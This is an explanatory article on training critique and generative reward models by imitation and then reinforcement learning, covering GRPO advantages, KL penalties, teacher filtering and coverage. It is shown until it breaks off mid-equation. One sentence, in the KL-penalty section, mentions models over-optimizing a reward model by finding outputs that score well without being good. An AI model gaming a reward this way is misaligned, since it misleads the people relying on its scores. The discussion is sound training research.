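# Training critique and reward models with imitation followed by reinforcement learning

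## What critics and reward models are, and the two ways to train them

A critic is a language model trained to read a question and an answer, usually another model's, and write a critique of the answer. The critique explains what is right and wrong with the answer and normally ends with a verdict that a program can check (correct or incorrect, A or B, or a score). A reward model grades answers so that another model can learn from the grades, and many newer reward models write a critique before they grade. Developers often train both kinds of model in two stages, first on example critiques and then by reinforcement learning on critiques that the model writes itself.

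### A faulty program and its critique

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for computer code and printed some of its critiques. One concerns a program that must count the substrings (unbroken stretches) of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones, for a given number k. The program, written by the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, counts the substrings with at most k zeros and those with at most k ones, then adds the two totals. This is wrong because it counts twice any substring that meets both conditions. For the string "10" and k = 1, the program returns 6, though the string has only three substrings.

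The critic's analysis is right that the program doesn't properly account for the overlap. It also includes a mistaken objection, that the program skips some substrings, when in fact each of the two counts is correct on its own. The advice to check every substring with nested loops would work, though slowly, and the final verdict, "Incorrect", is right. A reward that depends on only the reasoning, the advice or the verdict leaves the other two unchecked.

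A scalar reward model would have answered the same program with one number, say −1.3, and no reasons. Such a model usually learns from comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank several answers to the same prompt and trained the reward model r to minimize, over all pairs,

−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) )

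where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning: a gap of 2 amounts to a prediction that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

A generative reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. *IRPM* (2026) expresses this as the probability of the critique given the question and answer, multiplied by the probability of the score given the question, answer and critique. The score can vary between runs because the model may write a different critique each time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation by sampling several critiques and adding up their scores. Repeated sampling doesn't help a scalar reward model, because it returns the same score every time.

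People also call generative reward models judges, though usage varies. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for off-the-shelf models prompted to compare two answers, but classifies a trained model called JudgeLRM as a generative reward model. Generative reward models and critics differ more in purpose than in construction. In Xie and colleagues' classification, a generative reward model's critique is a by-product of the score, while a critic's text is meant to help somebody fix the answer. One network can do both jobs. Xie and colleagues had their critic assess each of two answers several times, and chose the answer it judged "Correct" more often. This procedure was 64.3% accurate on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers by the much stronger GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%.

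Pointwise judging gives each answer its own score or verdict, as the substring program does. Pairwise judging puts two answers side by side and picks one. *CE-RM* (2026) lists the dominance of pairwise judging among the limitations of current generative reward models, and Liu and colleagues point out that a pairwise judge can hardly rate a single answer and needs an extra procedure for three or more. But comparison seems to be the easier task. When *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested judges of generated video, the best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs, excluding ties, which was more than any pointwise judge. The pointwise judges, however, gave better calibrated scores for individual videos. This evidence comes only from video, though the trade-off plausibly holds for text as well.

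A critic's *discrimination* is how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones, and its *helpfulness* is how much an answer improves when its author revises it using the critique. For example, a critic that wrote only "Incorrect" under the substring program would discriminate correctly in that case, but it would hardly help the author fix the program.

Xie and colleagues describe helpfulness with two probabilities: the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. In their simulation, a tenth of first answers are correct. The two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 for a strong critic, and 0.7 and 0.15 for a weak one. After one revision, the share of correct answers is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% with the strong critic and 20.5% with the weak one. If revision continues indefinitely, the share settles at 75% with the strong critic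 and 33% with the weak one. The weak critic's share stays low because its revisions are twice as likely to make a correct answer wrong (0.3) as to correct a wrong one (0.15). Discrimination also matters here, because a critic that can recognize a correct answer can stop the revising.

### Why the grading of answers matters

Language models produce far more text and code than people can check, and some of it is hard for people to check at all. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight, and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) presents trained critics as one approach. The hope is that a good critique will help a person catch mistakes they would have missed alone.

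Reward models also matter because they steer the training of other models. For some mathematics and coding problems, a simple rule can check whether an answer is right. For most requests, as Liu and colleagues observe, there is no reference answer and there are many criteria, so the reward has to come from a model. The model being trained then learns from the reward model's errors. The scalar reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of people outside their training data only 69.6% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the labelers themselves, who agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

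### Imitation

The first way to train a critic is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It needs a collection D of examples, each with a question x, an answer y and a critique c that somebody considers good. (The critiques may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model itself with some help.) Write π(c | x, y) for the probability that the model, shown x and y, would write exactly the critique c. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss

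L = −E[ log π(c | x, y) ], averaged over the examples in D,

as small as possible. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Take a toy critique of three tokens to which the model gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. If training lifts the middle probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

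This loss doesn't measure whether the critique is true or helpful. It gives the word "Incorrect" at the end the same weight as each of the hundreds of other tokens, and it trains the model to imitate a mistaken sentence in an example as strongly as a correct one.

### Reinforcement

The second way needs no example critiques, only a means of scoring them. The model writes its own critique, some procedure gives that critique a reward r, and training makes well-rewarded critiques more likely. What the reward should be is a large question in its own right; for now it can be any number, for instance 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quantity to maximize is

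E[ r(x, y, c) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with the average taken over critiques c that the model itself writes. Leave the second term aside for a moment. There is no way to differentiate through "run the tests and see", but the gradient of the expected reward has a convenient form, E[ r · ∇ log π(c | x, y) ]. In practice, then, the training program samples some critiques, scores them, and shifts the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. This is the policy gradient (a policy being, in reinforcement learning, whatever chooses the actions, here the critic).

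The factor ∇ log π also appears in the gradient for supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a family of training methods by where the text comes from and what weight multiplies its gradient. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a fixed dataset and always gives it a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning uses text sampled from the current model and a weight that depends on the reward. Because that weight can be negative, reinforcement learning can lower the probability of a bad critique the model wrote, whereas imitation can only raise the probability of the example critiques.

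In the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the model has moved from a reference model π₀, usually the one that the imitation stage produced. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over critiques the current model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty to keep their model from over-optimizing the reward model, which means finding outputs that score well without being good. The penalty can also help keep a critic's output in the correct format. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a larger β instead.

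*DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL penalty for each token as u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19, which becomes less than 0.01 when multiplied by the paper's β of 0.04. Xie and colleagues set β forty times lower, at 0.001, so methods that use a KL penalty can differ widely in how strongly they restrain the model.

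### GRPO and a worked group

A raw reward is a poor weight, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem where every critique earns 1. Training needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that problem. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to predict it. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and Xie and colleagues found its predictions unstable when they tried PPO on critics. They suspect this is because a critique's quality depends on the whole text and is hard to assign to its parts.

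Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. For each problem the training program samples a group of outputs, scores them all, and gives output i the advantage

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

which then serves as the weight for every token of that output. (The full objective also limits how far one update may change any token's probability.)

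In the substring example, the critic might write eight critiques of the program, the group size that Xie and colleagues use. A coding model rewrites the program once for each critique, and a critique earns 1 if the rewritten program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful critique gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each of the six failures gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

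| Rewarded critiques, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed. *PearlVLA* (2026), a robotics paper, divides by the number of samples, as here, while *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one fewer, which would make the advantages in the worked group +1.62 and −0.54. Because all the tokens of a critique share one advantage, a successful revision would have reinforced the mistaken objection in the printed critique of the substring program as much as the correct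 one beside it.

In the first and last rows of the table, all eight critiques earn the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The critic gets no reward signal from such a group, and only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the model back towards its reference. Xie and colleagues count this as a benefit, since training then concentrates on problems where the quality of the critique makes a difference. But a critic that never writes a useful critique of some hard problem gets no signal from that problem, which is a large part of the case for starting with imitation.

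### Where the two-stage order comes from

Training by imitation and then reinforcement learning predates language-model critics. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions. They then started a second network from the same weights and trained it by policy gradient on games against earlier versions of itself. The second network won more than 80% of its games against the first, but the imitation network worked better inside AlphaGo's search. The researchers thought this was presumably because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. For the language model InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues adopted a method that earlier researchers had used for summarizing texts and continuing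 them in a given style. They fine-tuned a model on answers written by people, fitted a reward model to people's rankings, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to generative reward models more gradually. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from prompting, through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs, to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

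The case for the pipeline depends on a testable claim that imitation followed by reinforcement learning produces a better critic than either method alone. A fair test has to train all three critics from the same starting model and measure discrimination and helpfulness separately, since a critic may improve at one but not the other.

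## Learning to critique from examples

Example critiques are harder to get than example answers. A critique requires a flawed answer, someone who can find the flaw, and a description clear enough for whoever has to fix it. Researchers have obtained critiques from people, from stronger models, and from the model they want to train. The source matters because a model trained by imitation learns the writer's mistakes along with the writer's knowledge, so each method also needs a way to filter out bad examples.

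### Critiques written by people

In 2022, people were the obvious source of example critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One of their texts describes a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and its last words, "Minecraft Steve", show that the kingdom is in a video game. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The one-sentence critique points out that the summary should mention the video game.

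The researchers collected the data in rounds, because each new kind of example required output from a model trained on the earlier ones. Labelers first wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages. A model trained on these produced new summaries, and labelers marked whether each one contained a flaw and wrote critiques of the flawed ones. A model trained on those critiques produced new critiques, and labelers marked whether each was valid and helpful. One network learned all these tasks together. Training on the last set of labels taught the model to predict whether a person would call a critique helpful. The researchers could then filter out bad critiques by having the model write several and ranking them by that predicted probability.

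To test whether model-written critiques help people find flaws, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every fault they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight of the model's critiques. In one set of summaries, other labelers had planted a flaw meant to be hard to spot. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the critiques found it 45% of the time. The help didn't seem to make labelers accept many more invalid criticisms, since the people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, against 73% without assistance. On summaries written by the model, assisted labelers found something to criticize in 78% of cases rather than 54%, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. The model's critiques were still helpful much less often than critiques written by people.

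These figures are for models of the GPT-3 generation, on a task that took a person about ten minutes. In the same work, Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model judges answers with how well it explains their flaws, which bears more directly on what imitation can do. They took two of the model's answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. To test judging, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To test explaining, they had the model write a critique of each answer, and a person decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was. They then kept the answer with the less serious fault. If judging picks out better answers than explaining does, the model can apparently detect flaws that it doesn't put into words.

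Models were better at judging than at explaining for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one assigns true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. The reverse was true for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice questions about a text. The gap for summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for a wider public, says that models are better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, which is true of summarization but not of every task in the study.

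The gap is also hard to interpret. A model might recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor, and so judge correctly without having noticed any particular flaw it could explain. The measurement can also understate the gap, because a person checks each critique, so the model can try objections that it gives a low probability. Still, imitating tens of thousands of human-written examples of critiques and related tasks didn't reliably bring this critic's explanations up to the level of its judgments.

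Human critiques are also expensive. Xie and colleagues argue that relying on them limits how far a method can scale, and cite CriticGPT, a 2024 critic for code, as an example.

### A stronger model as the teacher

Having a stronger model write the examples removes most of that cost, but someone then has to catch its mistakes. The usual method is to choose questions with known answers and keep only the critiques whose verdicts match those answers.

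In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) built examples to train a model that solves mathematics problems by writing one step, criticizing it, then writing the next. They sampled 10,000 solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and had GPT-5 add a short justification and a score of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) after every step. A simple program then compared each final answer with the reference answer. If GPT-5's score for the last step disagreed with the program's result, they discarded the whole solution. This filter and some format checks left 5,056 solutions.

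GPT-5 writes all the justifications in these examples, and the reference answer provides only one yes-or-no check per solution. In a ten-step solution, the filter checks only the tenth score, so GPT-5's nine earlier scores and all ten of its justifications enter the training set unchecked.

*CE-RM* uses a much stricter filter because most of its questions have no reference answer. It starts with a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled "preferred". The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that *CE-RM* will later train scores both answers several times, and *CE-RM* discards the pairs on which the model scores the preferred answer higher more than 60% of the time. This leaves about 29,000 pairs, from which it samples 12,000, balanced by type of task.

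The much larger Qwen3-Max then writes three sets of evaluation criteria for each question, without seeing either answer. Using each set, it evaluates each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. That makes 18 evaluations per pair. The filter then works as follows:

1. Within each set of criteria, compare all three scores of the preferred answer with all three scores of the other. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 comparisons, and the preferred answer must win every one.
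2. Of the three sets of criteria, keep the one whose scores vary least between repetitions, and drop the pair if even that variance is above a threshold.
3. Of the three evaluations of an answer under those criteria, keep the one with the median score.

Say that one set of criteria produces the scores 8, 8.5 and 8 for the preferred answer and 6, 6 and 6.5 for the other, while a second set produces 9, 7 and 8 against 4, 6 and 5. Both pass the first test. The variances add up to about 0.11 for the first set and 1.33 for the second, so the first set stays, even though the second separates the two answers more widely. *CE-RM* treats low variance as a sign that the criteria are unambiguous. (Vague criteria that always lead to the same score would pass as well, though they would still have to put the preferred answer on top.)

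About 2,200 examples remain, each with only one of the pair's two answers. The same pairs are used again in the reinforcement stage, so the other answer is left out to keep the critic from learning from these examples which one people preferred. On every remaining pair, the small model fails at least 40% of the time and the large model never failed in 27 comparisons, which makes the large model a useful teacher on these pairs.

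The small model learns to imitate the criteria as well as the evaluation. The loss has one term for writing the criteria given only the question, and another for writing the evaluation given the question, an answer and the criteria. The model writes the criteria before seeing any answer so that all answers to a question are judged by the same criteria. In a test on Qwen3-Max without any training, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 79.8% with no explicit criteria to 81.5% with criteria written after seeing the answer, and 83.0% with criteria written from the question alone. On RewardBench the total gain was 0.6 points. RM-Bench has six answers to each question and RewardBench has two, and *CE-RM* concludes that shared criteria help more when there are more answers to compare. That may be right, but accuracy on RewardBench was already 90%, so it had less room to rise.

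### Several teachers and an editor

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiCritique, a method that combines the work of several models to try to repair critiques rather than only filter them out. GPT-4 was the usual teacher at the time, and others had trained critics on its critiques alone. Lan and colleagues argued that those critics inherited GPT-4's errors.

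The dataset contains 10,700 questions, each with three answers of different quality. GPT-4 first wrote a description of the task, a list of criteria and, except for mathematics and code, a reference answer. Four models (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) then critiqued every answer without seeing one another's critiques, which had easily influenced them in early trials. Each critique was a list with one item per flaw, giving the flaw's location, a description, a suggested repair, the criterion it violated and its severity. Finally, GPT-4 sorted every item from the four lists into one of seven quality categories and wrote a merged critique that kept the accurate items and corrected or dropped the flawed ones.

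The reinforcement stage reused the sorting of critique items into quality categories. People set a severity score for each category, and the sum of the scores of a critique's items measures how bad the critique is. Lan and colleagues paired critiques of the same answer whose totals differed by more than 5, then tested GPT-4's judgments by having four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. They trained a scalar reward model on the remaining 19,700 pairs and used PPO to train the critic against it.

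The critic started as a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, and two benchmarks followed it through both stages:

| Measure | Before | After imitation | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of critiques, graded by GPT-4 (1–10) | 3.73 | 5.71 | 6.07 |
| Correlation with people's scores for answers (× 100) | 38.78 | 58.15 | 63.28 |
| Quality of revised answers, graded by GPT-4 (1–10) | 3.32 | 5.78 | 6.33 |
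| Revised mathematics and code that is correct (%) | 14.48 | 19.33 | 19.26 |
| Verdicts on reasoning problems (F1, %) | 24.71 | 75.15 | 75.66 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Much of the 50-point gain in the last row may come from InternLM2 learning to do the task in the expected form, since Llama3-8B, a model of similar size with no special training as a critic, scored 70.71. PPO improved most measures slightly but did not raise the share of correct revisions in mathematics and code. Its gains depended on the check by revision. When Lan and colleagues left that check out, GPT-4's grade for the critiques fell to 4.84, lower than after imitation alone.

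The critic got a grade of 5.07 when trained on GPT-4's critiques alone and 5.17 when trained on the merged critiques from all four teachers (a separate experiment, so the figures don't match the table). The difference was larger for revisions of mathematics and code, of which 18.4% were correct with GPT-4's critiques and 20.9% with the merged ones. The grades call for some caution because GPT-4 wrote a quarter of the original critiques, edited the merged ones and then graded the result, although it had human critiques as a reference for the grading. The verdicts in the last row don't have this problem, since the benchmark compares them with known answers.

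### The model as its own teacher

A frontier model has no stronger model to learn from, but with some help it can write better critiques than it usually does, and can then learn to write such critiques without help.

Xie and colleagues gave their code critic hints based on the results of running the program. If the program passes all its tests, the hint is that the solution is correct and that short, positive feedback is enough. If every test fails, the hint is to start again from scratch. If only some fail, the hint contains details of the failure, such as the input, the expected output and the actual output, or the error message if the program crashed. For the program that counts substrings, the hint might contain the input "10" with k = 1, the expected output 3 and the actual output 6. The double counting is much easier to find when the critic knows that the total is twice the right number.

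The model samples critiques from π(c | x, y, h), where h is the hint. Supervised fine-tuning then minimizes −log π(c | x, y) on the same critiques, so the model has to produce them from the question and the program alone. The instructions forbid mentioning the hint, and Xie and colleagues delete critiques that still mention it, since a critic trained on them would learn to cite hints that don't exist. They generate one critique of one program for each problem.

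The new knowledge in these examples comes from the tests, and the model works out what the results mean. This works well if the fault is visible in the code once one knows to look for it. If it isn't, the example trains the model to name a specific fault it has no means of finding, which could teach it to name some fault confidently anyway. The deletion step doesn't prevent this. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, this stage taught the critic the format and made its verdicts more accurate but hardly improved the revised programs.

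In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters critiques pairs of answers without being told which one people preferred. It writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. The method, called Critic-RM, then uses the human preferences to filter the training set, keeping a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score.

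Filtering pairs by average score can keep bad critiques. Suppose for simplicity that each answer has three critiques, with scores of 8, 8 and 3 for the preferred answer and 5, 5 and 5 for the other. The preferred answer has the higher average, 6.3 to 5, so the pair stays, including the critique that scored the preferred answer 3. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which the same model either summarizes the ten critiques, on the theory that only sensible objections recur, or grades them and keeps the best two.

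The resulting reward model is a hybrid. It writes a critique, and an extra output layer reads the answer together with the critique and produces a number. The training loss is

λ · (loss on the example critiques) + (1 − λ) · (loss on the preferences)

with λ = 1 throughout the first pass over the data, so that the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass λ falls steadily to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because varied critiques are worth more than one pass, whereas reward models tend to overfit when they see the same preferences twice. Keeping λ constant, or learning the preferences first, gave worse results.

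On RewardBench, the version that keeps the two best critiques reached 90.5%. A scalar reward model trained from the same base model on the same preference data reached 86.4%, and the base model without further training, prompted to act as a judge, reached 84.0%. Yu and colleagues found that leaving out the filter made the model worse, particularly on harder comparisons of chat answers. They tested only one base model, and they warn that the method requires one that can already write decent critiques.

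### What copying teaches and what it leaves out

A trained critic needs to put its verdict where a program can find it, and imitation teaches this efficiently. Imitation also teaches a critic to prepare. Lan and colleagues had theirs write its own task description, criteria and reference answer before the critique. When they removed all three from the training examples, only 13.9% of revised answers in mathematics and code were correct, slightly less than before any training. Habits like these don't seem to take many examples. The improvement in Lan and colleagues' critics leveled off after about 12,000, and *CE-RM* used only 2,200.

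This training doesn't ensure that the critic reaches the right verdict, partly because the loss gives the verdict no more weight than any other token. In practice the verdict usually has even less influence on training, because the critique before it makes it predictable. Once a critique has explained that the program counts some substrings twice, the model already gives "Incorrect" a probability close to 1 and has almost nothing left to learn from it. At that point the model is practicing making its verdict agree with its critique. It decided whether the answer was correct earlier, where the text first committed to a fault, and the loss gives that place no special weight. Critic-RM offers one way to address this by adding a separate preference loss that trains the score directly.

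A critic can therefore learn to sound right without learning to tell good answers from bad ones. After imitation alone, Xu and colleagues' model accepted 98.8% of correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones, even though every training example ended with the right verdict.

With imitation, the critic also never learns what is wrong with its own attempts. Each example continues from a good beginning, written by somebody else or by the model in a successful attempt. In use, the critic continues from whatever it has just written, and if that includes a mistaken objection, it has seen no examples of noticing the mistake and withdrawing it. Self-written examples are closer to the critic's own style, but the filter has removed the failures, so the critic can't learn from those either. Saunders and colleagues noted a related limit, that their model was unlikely to write a critique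 that no labeler would have written.

A filter on verdicts can't catch critiques that reach the right verdict but give a false reason. Suppose a teacher examines 100 faulty answers. It finds the real fault in 60 of them, and for the other 40 it makes up a reason and guesses the verdict with even odds. Twenty of the guesses are right, so 80 critiques pass the filter, and a quarter of those give a false reason. On harder problems, the teacher might find only 20 of the 100 faults. Forty of its 80 guesses would then pass, and two-thirds of the surviving critiques would be wrong about the fault. So the filter helps least on hard problems, where a trained critic would be most useful. If the teacher tends to find fault with everything, even more false reasons pass, because its guesses about faulty answers are nearly always right.

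Repeating the evaluation, as *CE-RM* does, removes most lucky guesses but not a consistent bias. Guessing rarely gets 27 comparisons right, but a teacher that favoured longer answers could get every one right if the preferred answer was also longer. The critic would then learn to give whatever justification the teacher generated for its choice.

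## Why each stage supplies what the other lacks

The usual argument for combining imitation and reinforcement learning has two parts. Reinforcement learning needs good critiques to reward, and imitation makes the critic produce them more often. Reinforcement learning also gives the critic practice with its own mistakes, which imitation does not. How well the first part holds depends on the choice of reward.

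### How often a group is worth learning from

GRPO learns only from groups in which some critiques earn more than others. If each critique of an answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, a group of eight has mixed rewards with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

because p⁸ is the chance that all eight succeed and (1 − p)⁸ the chance that all eight fail.

| Chance that one critique succeeds | Groups of eight with mixed rewards |
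|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |

At p = 0.01, the training program has to sample about 13 groups, or about 100 critiques, to get one group with any signal. If imitation raises p to 0.3, such groups become twelve times as common.

A refinement reward, which depends on whether the revised answer is correct, can easily put a critic near the top of this table. For the program that counts substrings, the critic earns the reward only if it finds the double counting and describes it clearly, and the coding model then repairs it. An untrained critic may earn it once in a hundred attempts.

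When the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic that picks "Correct" or "Incorrect" at random is right half the time, so 99% of its groups have mixed rewards. But these rewards carry little information about the reasoning. Suppose that one critique in ten rests on sound reasoning and always reaches the right verdict, while the other nine guess. Then 55% of critiques earn the reward, and 82% of those are lucky guesses. Training still favours sound reasoning on average. With the group formula for advantages, a sound critique gets about +0.90, while a guess gets either +0.90 or −1.11, for an average of −0.10. But it takes many samples to distinguish that difference from luck.

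A shortage of signal can explain why a critic needs imitation before training with a refinement reward, but not before training with a verdict reward, where the likelier reasons are format and habits of reasoning. Poor formatting can also cause a shortage of signal, because a verdict that the program can't find earns nothing. If a critic guesses at random and puts a readable verdict in only 2% of its critiques, it succeeds 1% of the time, and only 8% of its groups contain both successes and failures.

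Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. They applied reinforcement learning directly to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, and no run improved it. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the program that assigned rewards couldn't extract an answer from them. They note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 found imitation unnecessary with a different base model, so the need for it depends on how well the base model already follows instructions.

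The shortage may not fully explain refinement rewards either. Imitation hardly improved the revised programs in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so it can't have raised their code critic's average success rate by much.

### Coverage matters more than accuracy

An average success rate can mislead. A critic that succeeds 30% of the time on every problem produces groups containing both successes and failures 94% of the time. A critic that always succeeds on 30% of problems and never on the rest has the same average but never produces such a group, so it can't learn from GRPO.

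The two critics differ in coverage, the chance that at least one of many samples is good. Researchers call coverage with K samples pass@K. It is the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that a single sample for a problem is good. Pass@8 is 94% for the steady critic and 30% for the uneven one.

Imitation can reduce coverage while it improves accuracy. Training keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already writes easily, and this takes probability away from other responses, some of which are also good. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small model that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight valid paths from start to goal. The model saw all eight equally often in pretraining, but the imitation examples followed a rule that selected one. Standard imitation gave the best accuracy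 on a single attempt. Dropping examples once the model had learned them lowered single-attempt accuracy, but the model then found the selected path much more often within eight attempts.

TailSFT, their method for language models, applies the same idea. It records every example's loss before training. At each step, it drops a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose losses have fallen furthest from their recorded values, and trains on the rest. An example whose loss has gone from 2.0 to 0.5 would therefore be dropped before one that has gone from 0.4 to 0.3, although the second has the lower loss. This is meant to preserve the original model's information about which good responses are likely.

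Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and code, and compared TailSFT with standard imitation in 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. TailSFT gave higher pass@16 in 15 of them, while single-attempt accuracy rose in some and fell in others. They then ran GRPO on both kinds of fine-tuned model in five matched comparisons. The TailSFT model finished with higher single-attempt accuracy in all five, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points, although it had started behind in the three coding comparisons. In one of those three, it went from solving 51.4% of problems before GRPO to 73.5% after, while the standard model went from 53.0% to 69.6%.

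These models wrote solutions rather than critiques, and the gains are modest, but the result is still a reason not to choose the best imitation checkpoint by its accuracy. A developer of critics who wants to use pass@K instead has to apply it to revised answers. It measures almost nothing when applied to verdicts, because a critic that flips a coin gets at least one of 16 verdicts right more than 99.99% of the time.

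### Reinforcement is slow to change how a response begins

Imitation can also help reinforcement learning without itself improving accuracy. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The base model solved 1.0% of the test puzzles. After imitating 763 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, it solved 0.2%. GRPO then raised this to 82.0%, well above what the base model reached through GRPO alone.

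Chen and colleagues suggest that token order is part of the reason. All the tokens in a response share one reward, so an opening that leads into careful reasoning gains no advantage until the model can also carry that reasoning through to a correct answer. The early tokens would therefore change last. To test this, they took responses from successive points in reinforcement learning and measured how improbable each token would have been for the model before that stage. The most improbable tokens first appeared near the end of the responses and moved towards the beginning as training went on. Imitation, by contrast, changed the early tokens strongly and at once. Sampling more randomly during reinforcement learning left the learning curve similar, so it did not substitute for imitation.

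The opening of a critique probably matters a great deal. A critic that begins with "The program is correct because" has given a verdict before checking the program, whereas one that begins by working out the expected output for a small input may find that the program returns 6 instead of 3. If reinforcement learning is slow to replace the first opening with the second, imitating a few hundred examples of the second beforehand could save a lot of training.

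But the evidence for this mechanism is limited. Chen and colleagues took these measurements on MATH, a set of competition problems, where imitation didn't help. After 100 steps of GRPO, the model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 solved 55.4% of the test problems, while the base model trained without imitation solved 58.2%. The results may differ between the tasks because the base model already solved 23.8% of the MATH problems before any training, so it had less need of a new way to begin.

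### Practice on the critic's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning also gives the critic practice with its own mistakes, which imitation lacks. If a critique has 20 sentences and each has a 3% chance of introducing a mistaken claim, 46% of critiques will contain at least one. Reinforcement learning samples such critiques and rewards those that still reach a good conclusion.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object to this standard argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). A robot that has gone off course can steer back, but a language model can't delete a token it has written, so it isn't obvious that it can recover without some way to backtrack. A critic can backtrack by writing that an earlier objection was mistaken. Chen and colleagues' model learned phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" from imitation, but they didn't improve its accuracy at first. Imitation may therefore teach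 a critic how to withdraw a claim, and reinforcement learning may teach it when to do so.

An equation from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, puts the two stages in the same terms. Write c* for an example critique and π(c) for the probability that the model writes critique c (leaving out the question and answer to keep the notation short). The imitation gradient for that example equals

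E[ ( 1[c = c*] / π(c) ) · ∇ log π(c) ] = ∇ log π(c*)

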